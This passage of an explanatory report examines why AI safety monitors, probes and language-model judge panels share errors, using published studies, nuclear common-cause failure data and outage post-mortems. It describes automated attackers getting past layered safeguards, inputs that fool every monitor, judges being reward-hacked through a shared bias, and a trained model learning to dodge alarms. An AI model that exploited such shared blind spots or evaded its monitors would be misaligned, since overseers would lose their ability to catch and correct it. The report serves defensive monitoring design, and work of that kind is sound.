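Gorbett and colleagues obtained two verdicts on each claim from each model. The first was the model's text answer: they asked whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". The second came from a probe that read the activations in the model's last layer. They built two kinds of probe, and the figures below are for the simpler one, which compares a claim's activations with the average activations for true claims and for false claims.

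At the original thresholds, both text answers in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many models answer "Yes" too readily. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted each model's threshold until its text answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. The formula then separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation.

| Share of false claims | Text answers | Probes |
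|---|---|---|
| Both accept, if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Probes reduced false agreement by about a third, and nearly all the improvement came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison favours the probes, since only they were trained on labelled claims. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA and from 20.7% to 12.9% on RTE, but it did not change on Geometry of Truth and rose slightly on BoolQ.

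A developer might have a person review each case where two models disagree. With these probes, that would have caught only 43% of the more accurate probe's errors. The other probe made the same errors in the remaining cases, so nobody would have reviewed them.

### Pairing models from different families

Choosing the second model from another family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise may be misleading, because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average.

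When Gorbett and colleagues left those two models out, false agreement for the simpler probe was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. For the other probe, it was 8.4% both within and across families. The one-point improvement disappeared when they compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from under 1% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to choosing a pair.

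Picking the least correlated pair did not work well either. On Geometry of Truth, that pair accepted 4.9% of false claims together, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

### A check that needs no labels

Measuring joint misses normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They gave each model two contradictory claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

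Counting these double contradictions gives a minimum rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds them and false agreement must be at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are wrong but consistent, so they look like correct answers.

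How many shared errors the check catches depends on how the models err. With the original thresholds, it caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset, mainly because models that say "Yes" too often contradict themselves. After the threshold adjustment, it caught 30% to 78%. Training on both claims of each pair had made the simpler probes more consistent but not necessarily correct. On BoolQ, the check caught only 5% of their shared errors, because in 73% of those errors both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

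The same limit would apply to the hospital whose payment log leaves out the account number. Two language-model judges might both accept "this money is going to the usual supplier" and reject "this money is going to someone else". Because each judge's answers are consistent, the check would miss the error and the money would go to the fraudster.

If both judges accepted both claims, the hospital would know that they shared an error, but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Someone also has to write the claims so that exactly one is true. The check can help rule out a bad pair of monitors before anyone pays for labelled cases, but a good result does not show that their errors are independent.

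Without labels, a developer can also look for shared errors by reviewing cases where the monitors agree but at least one is unsure. When Gorbett and colleagues picked out the least confident tenth of jointly accepted claims this way, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. This method would not find errors that both monitors make confidently.

### A more accurate monitor or a more different one

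A more accurate second monitor can reduce joint misses even if its errors are more correlated with the first monitor's. If the developer replaces B, which misses 5%, with a monitor that misses 2%, the joint miss rate falls from 2.5% to at most 2%, whatever the correlation. A replacement that misses 20% would have to be almost independent of A to do as well as B. If its correlation with A were 0.15, half of B's, the pair would miss 3.8%.

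The relative benefit of lowering the correlation and lowering a monitor's miss rate changes as monitors improve. For two equally good monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the table compares halving the correlation with halving the second monitor's miss rate.

| Each monitor misses | Both miss at the start | Correlation halved | Second monitor's miss rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
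| 10% | 3.7% | 2.35% | 2.46% |
| 1% | 0.31% | 0.16% | 0.22% |

The probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested wrongly accepted about a fifth of false claims. At that error rate, better accuracy helps more than lower correlation. At a 1% error rate, lower correlation helps more, because correlation accounts for nearly all the joint misses. The study therefore doesn't show that differences between two very good monitors are unimportant.

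A comparison between a pair of monitors and a single monitor should hold the false alarm rate constant, since a monitor can always catch more by flagging more. When each monitor in Karne's best pair flagged 1% of harmless requests, the pair missed 108 of the 344 harmful requests, compared with 153 for the better monitor alone. But the pair together flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. With its threshold loosened to flag the same 1.8%, the better monitor missed 116 by itself, so at equal false alarm rates the pair caught only 8 more harmful requests.

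## Estimating what a larger set of monitors is worth

OpenAI's internal monitoring has five layers, and a developer could add more. Comparing monitors in pairs doesn't show how much the fifth one adds, and its contribution also depends on how the developer combines the monitors' verdicts.

### Votes and alarms

Suppose five monitors check every payment that a hospital's AI assistant makes. The hospital could block a payment only when at least three monitors flag it, or it could average their risk scores and block any payment whose average exceeds some limit. With either rule, one monitor's mistake does harm only if enough of the others err in the same direction. The hospital could instead let any one monitor block a payment. A fraud would then succeed only if all five monitors missed it, but one false alarm would block a legitimate payment.

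For votes and averages, the useful figure is the effective number of monitors, which is the number of independent monitors that would give the same gain from averaging as the correlated ones in use. For alarms, it is the all-miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every monitor misses. A set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if exactly one of the five monitors catches each fraud, the all-miss rate is zero, but a majority vote would miss every fraud.

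### The effective number

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If each monitor's error has variance v (a measure of how widely the errors spread), the average of n independent monitors has variance v ÷ n. Correlated errors cancel less. The variance of the sum then contains n terms of size v, one for each monitor, and n × (n − 1) terms of size r × v, where r is the average error correlation between two monitors. Dividing by n² gives

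variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n.

A set of m independent monitors would have variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

As n grows, this approaches 1 ÷ r and never exceeds it.

| Monitors | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
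| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 |

The right-hand column uses a correlation measured on real models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

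The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, with an interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by almost nothing.

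Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. If their errors were independent, judges this accurate would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

Kohli tried several ways to raise the effective number of judges. Rewording the prompt left it at about 2.2, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Keeping only the best judge from each family did too, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

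Hard cases are one source of correlation, but sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independence. Difficulty could still be the main cause, because an item that people find easy may be hard for a language model.

People did better than this, as Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on which of three sets of items they labelled. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100, and no fixed group of ten people answered all the items. The comparison also favours people, because the answer key was their own majority vote.

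More judges do not seem to help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of items and found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. A different panel of 32, asked to identify toxic comments, was worth 1.68. The count depends on what is measured. When Li and colleagues measured how closely the spread of the 32 judges' answers matched the spread of human answers, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people.

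They also tried to improve small panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two with weaker judges that made different mistakes. In all eight tests, this made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

### Panels that beat their best member

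A panel can have a low effective number and still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked language models whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. They gave three different prompts to one model from each of seven families, making 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. But their majority vote was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

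Voting removed about 60% of the average judge's errors in the Amazon study but only 14% in Kohli's. The correlations in the two studies are almost the same, so they can't explain the difference. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces variance, but a majority vote corrects an error only if most of the judges are right on that item.

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Amazon's descriptions came from a process designed to give each claim a definite answer, and on 78% of the products more than 85% of the judges agreed. Most errors there were scattered, so the majority could outvote them. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about, and the judges often made the same mistake of seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. But a panel can do worse than its best judge even when the answers are clear. In another of Kohli's tests,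 where the judges picked the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%.

The Amazon panel's lead is also less certain than it looks. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the reference label without human review because the panel's majority agreed with it. If the label and the majority were both wrong, the panel was still marked correct, and a judge that gave the right answer was marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels rejected 12, which suggests that about 2% of all products have a wrong label that counts in the panel's favour. The panel's real accuracy is therefore nearer 93%. The best judge would match that only if it had been right on about three-quarters of these mislabelled products, so the panel probably still leads, but by less than three points.

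Three judges from different model families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for three copies of one model with different prompts. A developer who wants three votes should therefore use models from different families.

### Why pairs are not enough for alarms

The effective number of independent judges is the wrong measure for alarms. Each of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on about 32% of the items. If the nine behaved like 2.2 independent judges in every respect, they would all have been wrong on about 86 of the same items, but they were all wrong on 51. Multiplying the nine error rates, as if the judges were independent, gives 0.04 items, which is much further off.

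Knowing the correlation between every pair of monitors isn't enough to estimate the value of a larger set either. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all harmful cases, and the cases fall into four equally common types. The table shows which types each monitor misses in two such sets.

| Type of harmful case | Missed in the first set by | Missed in the second set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
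| 2 | A only | B and C |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | A and B |

In both sets, each monitor misses two of the four types, or 50%. Any two monitors have exactly one missed type in common, or 25%, which is what independence predicts for a pair. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and a developer who tested only pairs could not tell the two sets apart. But the first set lets through 25% of harmful cases and the second lets through none, while three fully independent monitors would let through 12.5%.

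The remedy is to run every monitor on the same harmful cases and count the cases they all miss. Testing a set of any size this way takes no more cases than testing a pair.

### Sixty-seven models and one set of problems

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the corresponding rate for 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model alone was wrong on 16.4%.

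Chen tested whether pairwise correlations could have predicted how often all 67 language models failed on the same problem. The test used a standard statistical model that gives each language model a hidden score on each problem and counts a score that is too low as a failure. Part of the score comes from a difficulty common to all the language models, and the rest comes from chance. Chen set the weight of the common part from how often pairs of language models failed together. The statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems. The real rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

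The prediction was right for two models, as expected, because it was based on data from pairs. As Chen included more models, it fell further below the actual all-wrong rate. This would happen if there were a small group of problems that every model gets wrong. Those problems would barely affect the figures for any one pair but would account for most of the all-wrong rate of a large set.

The excess is only about 10 problems (17 against about 7 predicted), so it would disappear if 10 of the 17 had a wrong answer key or a marking fault that affected every model. Chen had already re-marked everything after finding that an earlier marking program misread long answers. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers in this kind of model, without converting it to a correlation between hidden scores, would have made the count look like 32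 times the prediction instead of 2.5 times.

Other tests gave similar results. All 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems, about three times as many as predicted (90% interval: 1.5 to 6.2 times). For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10.

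Guessing probably explains much of that difference. If a question has four options, some of 52 models will pick the right one even if none of them knows the answer. Monitors give yes-or-no verdicts, so guesses can lower their all-miss rate too, but they also cause false alarms. If 67 monitors each flagged a random 2% of cases, together they would flag 74% of harmful cases and 74% of harmless ones.

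Chen's results come from problems in mathematics, code and science, so 5.2% is not an estimate of how often a set of monitors would miss harmful actions. But the estimate for 67 models was less than half the measured rate even though it used every pairwise correlation, and a similar estimate for monitors could also be too low.

### The common-cause fraction

Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate how often several backups fail together, usually from very few such failures. One widely used shortcut is the common-cause fraction, or beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups.

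Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the common-cause fraction is 5%. A shared cause disables both pumps with probability 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Each pump also has a 0.95% chance of failing independently, so the chance that both do is 0.95% × 0.95%, or about 0.009%. Both pumps therefore fail about 0.06% of the time, roughly six times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. In this simple model the shared cause disables every pump, so adding a third would lower the figure only to about 0.05%.

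The US figures come from a database of nuclear plant failures that the Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Two analysts decide whether each reported event meets the criteria, a risk specialist reviews their work, and outside experts check the result (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, 2021). Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions still depend on engineering judgement.

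Of 321 common-cause events from 1995 to 2005, only 32 were complete, meaning that every redundant component failed at the same time from a shared cause. In the other 289, for example, a component may have only degraded, or components may have failed some time apart. Analysts give these events less weight. They also convert events from larger groups of components into estimates for smaller groups, and vice versa. For pairs, this produced the equivalent of 38 double failures among 2,167 failure events, or 1.7%.

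Data from 1991 to 2005 put the estimate at 4.1%, and extending the period by two years lowered it to 2.6%. For several years, the published reports gave 2.6% while the software behind their estimates still used 4.1%. The current figures, from *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), are based on data from 1997 to 2015 and are about 2% for both components in a pair and 0.5% for all three in a group of three.

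These percentages are shares of failure events, and the common-cause fraction for a pair is about twice as large. Out of 100 failure events in a pair, 98 would involve only one component and 2 would involve both. Each component would fail 51 times, 49 alone and 2 with its partner, so about 4% of its failures would also disable its backup.

The fraction leaves out overlapping outages, apparently including TAT-14's, so a developer has to estimate those separately. Two monitors that each crash once a month and take two hours to restart are both down by coincidence only about once in 15 years. But if 4% of each monitor's crashes were shared with the other, those shared crashes alone would disable both about once every two years. Faster restarts would make the shared outages shorter but not rarer.

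### The floor under the joint miss rate

A log that leaves out some harmful actions sets a minimum joint miss rate for all the monitors that read it, and any other shared cause of misses does the same. Let s be the share of harmful cases in which some shared cause makes every monitor miss, and let m be each monitor's miss rate on the remaining cases, where the misses are independent. For n monitors,

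all-miss rate = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ.

Adding a monitor shrinks the last term but not the first. In the table, each monitor misses 10% of ordinary cases, and the shared cause affects 1 harmful case in 1,000.

| Monitors | All miss with no shared cause | All miss with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.09% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

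The second monitor removes about nine-tenths of the misses. The fifth removes less than a tenth of the misses that remain, and no number of similar monitors would bring the miss rate below 0.1%.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves a version of this for layered AI safeguards that may have different miss rates. A developer may want to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous cases get past every layer. If a shared cause could disable all the layers in 1 case in 1,000, the developer cannot show this by improving the layers or adding more that the same cause can disable. The developer has to make the shared cause rarer or add a layer that it does not affect. The proof assumes that the shared cause always defeats every layer, so the real rate may be lower if some layers sometimes survive.

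A test of two monitors would hardly reveal a shared cause this rare. In the table, it raises a pair's joint miss rate from 1% to 1.1%, a difference that a test on 1,000 cases could not distinguish from chance. But it multiplies the all-miss rate of five monitors by about 100.

### Whether AI developers can borrow the nuclear figures

A developer who applied the 4% figure from nuclear plants to AI monitors could underestimate joint misses by a factor of six. For two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful cases, that figure gives a joint miss rate of about 0.05%. With an error correlation of 0.3, which is lower than the average in Kohli's study, the formula for two monitors gives 0.31%.

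The common-cause fraction is probably larger for AI. Pumps and valves wear out one at a time, so even two identical pumps usually fail on different days. Two identical copies of a classifier miss the same inputs, which makes their fraction 100%. Different models fall somewhere in between, and an attacker who finds an input that fools all of them can use it repeatedly.

Nuclear engineers also treat software differently from hardware such as pumps. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the method for software failures in nuclear plants' digital control systems and stress the features specific to software. The hardware figures are a better guide to AI monitors that stop running than to monitors that misjudge a case, because a power cut or a failed server is the same kind of event as a hardware failure. Even then, one faulty update can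 stop every monitor that receives it.

The current nuclear figures draw on 19 years of reports about equipment that changes slowly. Developers may replace the model behind a monitor several times a year, so a fraction measured on last year's monitors may not apply to this year's.

Nuclear engineers' methods are easier to apply to AI monitors than their figures are. Ma and Kvarfordt recommend using data on the specific component and system where there is enough, combining data from similar components where there isn't, and using generic figures only when neither is suitable. A developer could likewise start with all-miss counts from its own set of monitors and use results from other sets only where its own counts are too low, labelling those results as borrowed.

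Their report corrects one misleading count of this kind. For a type of backup pump driven by a steam turbine, the original estimate drew on about 60 single failures and no common-cause failures, which suggested that the pumps rarely failed together. But most of the plants in the sample had only one such pump, so they could not have had a common-cause failure. Once Ma and Kvarfordt excluded those plants, no failures to start remained in the data, and the estimate rose from 0.6% to the generic figure of 2%. A developer would make the same mistake by counting tests in which only one monitor was running as evidence that its monitors rarely fail together.

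## Testing the assembled safeguards

Counting the cases that every monitor misses is enough if all the monitors receive the same input and none affects another. In practice, monitors often run in sequence, and an earlier one can change what a later one receives. Suppose the hospital adds account numbers to its payment log, and its judge then catches 95 of 100 test frauds. If a privacy filter deletes bank details before the judge reads the log, the account numbers won't reach the judge, even though the filter and the judge would each pass their own tests.

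Opponents also make separate figures less reliable, because they search for the cases that the monitors miss.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) separate three questions that developers tend to treat as one.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are two safeguards weak on the same kinds of harm? | Attack each one separately and compare which harmful requests succeed in some wording |
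| Do they miss the same input? | Run both on identical text and fill in the two-by-two table |
| What gets through the assembled set? | Attack the whole set as it will run in use |

Testing two monitors separately can give a different result from testing them together. A fraudster might get a fake invoice past a hospital's classifier with one email and past its judge with another, while no single email fools both. The two monitors are then weak on the same kind of fraud, but their joint miss rate is zero.

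Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, two small models from 2023. Five of the safeguards could block a request: two filters for unusual text, two probes and a "guard" language model. The other two changed how the model responded. One added an instruction encouraging it to refuse, and the other gave it several slightly altered copies of a request and followed the majority of its answers. An automated attacker that adapted to each safeguard tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers ran every attack three times. The results below are for Vicuna unless otherwise noted.

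For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the attacker's successes ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the experiment could not distinguish any of the pairs from two attacks on an unprotected model. When the attacker ran repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, its successes in one run had an average correlation of 0.62 with its successes in another, and this baseline varied from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded the average, by at most 0.026.

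Differences in difficulty between requests explain much of the correlation, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some harmful answers were easy to get from Vicuna whichever safeguards were used. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the average correlation. A developer who ranked pairs of safeguards by these correlations would therefore mostly be measuring the difficulty of the test requests, though this doesn't show that the safeguards failed independently.

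The comparison on identical inputs could also mislead. On 800 prompts, one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. A developer can avoid misreading such a result by also running the unprotected model on the same prompts. That check also shows whether the blocked attacks would have succeeded. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked ones would have failed anyway.

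### What the whole set let through

The guard model stopped 97% of attacks by itself, which left few for the other six safeguards to stop, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without it. The assembled six let through 57% of attacks, although only 47% had succeeded against all six in the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but part of it is probably chance variation between runs. An attacker that fails on a request in one run may succeed in the next, so counting only the requests that succeed in all six separate runs gives a low figure. The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests against unprotected Vicuna. By the formula for joint misses, if two such runs had a correlation of 0.62, the attacker would succeed in both on only about 67% of requests, even though neither run had a safeguard. Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards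 separately made the set look safer than it was.

When tested separately on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the seven safeguards refused 60 between them. The assembled set refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The result for false refusals was identical in all three repeats, so luck cannot explain it. The two safeguards that alter the model's instructions or input probably caused the extra refusals, because together they can cause refusals that neither causes by itself.

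The guard model alone let through 9 of 300 attacks and refused 26 of the 100 harmless requests. With the other six safeguards added, 7 attacks got through and 83 harmless requests failed. Current models may behave quite differently from Vicuna, so a developer shouldn't rely on these rates. But testing each safeguard separately would have missed most of the increase in failed harmless requests.

### Errors that every judge shares

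Developers often have several language models judge a system's answers and keep the answer with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when the judges share an error. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, part of which may be common to all the judges.

Suppose every judge gives 10 extra points to answers that sound confident. This causes no disagreement between the judges, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. Nobody can tell from the scores whether confident answers really are 10 points better or every judge overrates them by 10, because the scores would be the same either way. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges. Judges who agree closely can therefore share a large error, and judges who disagree a lot may still have a fairly accurate average.

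Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates makes this worse, because the judges often overrate the winner. If nine judges' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.39, the figure from Kohli's panel, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If a system writes 100 equally good answers and keeps the top-scoring one, its score will be about 17 points too high on average. With 100 judges, it would still be about 16 points too high.

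For errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and leaving aside any error that affects all answers to a question equally, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × ln K),

where v is the variance of the error in the average score and K is the number of candidates. The limit is about 21 points in this example. It rises slowly with K, so a longer search gives a shared error more room to affect the choice.

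Five judges also chose among 32 answers from a small model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but the panel chose a correct answer for only 10%. The panel still beat the average single judge by about three percentage points. The small model was right only about 3% of the time, so the judges had few correct answers to find, and the result may not apply to stronger models.

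Detecting a shared error requires a reference outside the panel. For the hospital, this could be a supplier's confirmation that the money arrived. A stronger language model is a weaker reference, because its own mistakes will look like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges as possible references and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. In theory, two references can solve the problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. This is more plausible for an exact calculation and a person than for two similar models.

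Training also pushes a model towards high scores, so if alarms lower its score, it may learn to avoid triggering them instead of avoiding the behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic added to some of its training environments, modified so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

### Plant harmful cases and follow them to the end

A developer can test the whole process by planting a known harmful case at the start and following it through. At the hospital, an employee could pose as a supplier and email the AI assistant new bank details for an account the hospital owns. If the next payment reaches that account, the hospital has found a weakness without losing any money.

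The safeguards pass this test only if somebody acts on the flag. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, a later filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers act on 75% of what they receive, only 54% of the planted cases lead to action.

Companies publish results for only part of this chain, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which examines monitors that read records of AI agents' work afterwards. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted cases, but not how many of those cases reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of planted cases that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time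 to detection.

A test of one part is easily mistaken for a test of the whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic revised it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

Planted cases can also reveal routes that the monitors don't cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. A planted request sent through a contractor's account would probably have exposed the gap. Testing the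 classifiers by themselves, or sending the request through the public product, would have missed it.

Testers should also record which monitor stopped each case. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of four layers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless samples. The system stopped 48 of the harmful samples, and a single layer, a language-model judge, made every block. The other layers served other purposes, such as isolating programs and keeping records, so the test gave no evidence that any of them could back up the judge.

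If the system handles every planted case correctly, the route from action to response works for cases like those. After 300 such cases without a miss, the 3 ÷ n rule puts the miss rate below about 1%. The developer still doesn't know how the system would handle attacks that look different, or whether the backups contributed anything.

### Switch off each monitor in turn

The developer tests the backups by repeating the planted cases with one monitor switched off at a time. Suppose 4 of 100 planted frauds get past the hospital's monitors when all of them are on, 5 when the classifier is off and 30 when the judge is off. On these cases, the other monitors can nearly replace the classifier but miss many of the frauds the judge catches.

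The developer has to decide what switching a monitor "off" means, especially if the monitors run in sequence. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested a gateway from their own research group that screens text for instructions meant to hijack an AI assistant. Half of the 25,000 test prompts were attacks. Earlier checks sent 7,453 uncertain prompts to a classifier, and the researchers compared three ways of switching that classifier off.

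| What happened to the classifier's prompts | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The gateway allowed them unless a later check objected | 674 |
| The gateway left them unresolved, which usually meant blocking them | 135 |
| The gateway treated them as malicious, its normal response to a missing classifier | 12 |

The same classifier looks important in the first result and almost useless in the last. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sampled 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their value. Only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the inputs of a removed part.

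The researchers also recommend a test that leaves the classifier connected but forces it to give the same verdict every time. Forcing it to answer "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while forcing it to answer "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier could therefore affect only 152 decisions, all of them about attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that always answered "malicious". The researchers confirmed this by installing a much stronger classifier, which correctly identified 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway's cautious rules still blocked them all.

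If the remaining monitors catch the planted cases with one monitor off, they can cover for it on cases of that kind. They may not cover for two at once, and Eslamimehr recommends testing what happens when several safeguards degrade together. Five monitors require 5 tests with one off and 10 with two off. As with the 911 circuits, such tests may not reveal a service that the monitors share.

### Cut a shared service on purpose

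The dependency inventory gives the developer a list of services to switch off in tests, and Cloudflare's experience shows why each should be switched off completely. The company ran its main management systems from three data centres in Oregon, designed to back each other up. It had tested switching off two of the sites, separately and together. At the third, it had switched off only the equipment in the shared backup system.

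On 2 November 2023, one of three Cloudflare sites lost power. Some services at the other two then failed because they needed two log-processing systems that ran only at the site that had lost power (Prince, 2023, *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*). Cloudflare restored most of its management systems after about six hours by using backup sites in Europe, but full recovery took until 4 November.

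Cloudflare spent the following months removing such dependencies and ran a test cut in February 2024. The test exposed a flaw in the system that sends logs to customers, but a backup in Amsterdam took over, so customers did not notice. On 26 March, the same Oregon site lost power again. According to *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024), Cloudflare's dashboard and programming interfaces were working normally within seven minutes, without anyone intervening. Its analytics still depended on the site and did not fully recover until later that day. The test only partly explains the faster recovery, since Cloudflare had also moved its databases and added capacity.

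Google has found similar problems through disaster drills, in the systems people need during an emergency. In one drill, described in *Weathering the Unexpected*, the company simulated an earthquake by disconnecting a data centre near its headquarters. This disrupted the login system and locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but redirecting them required a system the outage had also disabled. Some teams had moved their services to their own workstations as an improvised backup, but these failed when the testers disconnected the headquarters too.

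A developer could test AI monitors by disconnecting a cloud region or model provider and planting harmful cases during the outage. This would show whether actions wait to be checked or go ahead unchecked, and whether the alarm still reaches a person. The test should continue until normal service returns, because returning traffic can cause a second failure. In November 2023, a backlog of repeated requests overwhelmed Cloudflare's backup site when it started up.

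These tests carry risks. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue. Testing on a separate copy of the system is safer, but the copy may have different settings. Google exempts services that it already knows will fail, since it would learn nothing new from breaking them, but a team can't skip a test by claiming that its service would pass. Cutting a path in the live system also leaves it without a spare, as TAT-14 was after its first fault, so the developer should first check that the backup works and that nothing else is awaiting repair.

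If the monitors keep working while a service is cut off, they can do without it for as long as the test lasted, but a longer outage might still stop them. At the Oregon site, batteries that should have lasted about ten minutes began to fail after four, so a three-minute test would not have revealed the problem. Cutting off a service also doesn't test what happens when it stays up but gives useless answers, as Cloudflare's older bot detector did in 2025.

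### Keep some cases hidden from the developers

Monitors that do well on familiar cases can do badly on new ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but it flagged 26% of the harmless requests in another test set. The guard model, the best safeguard in the set, let through 3% of attacks from the first automated attacker but 19% from a second one, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tested the guard model only against the first attacker would have had too much confidence in it.

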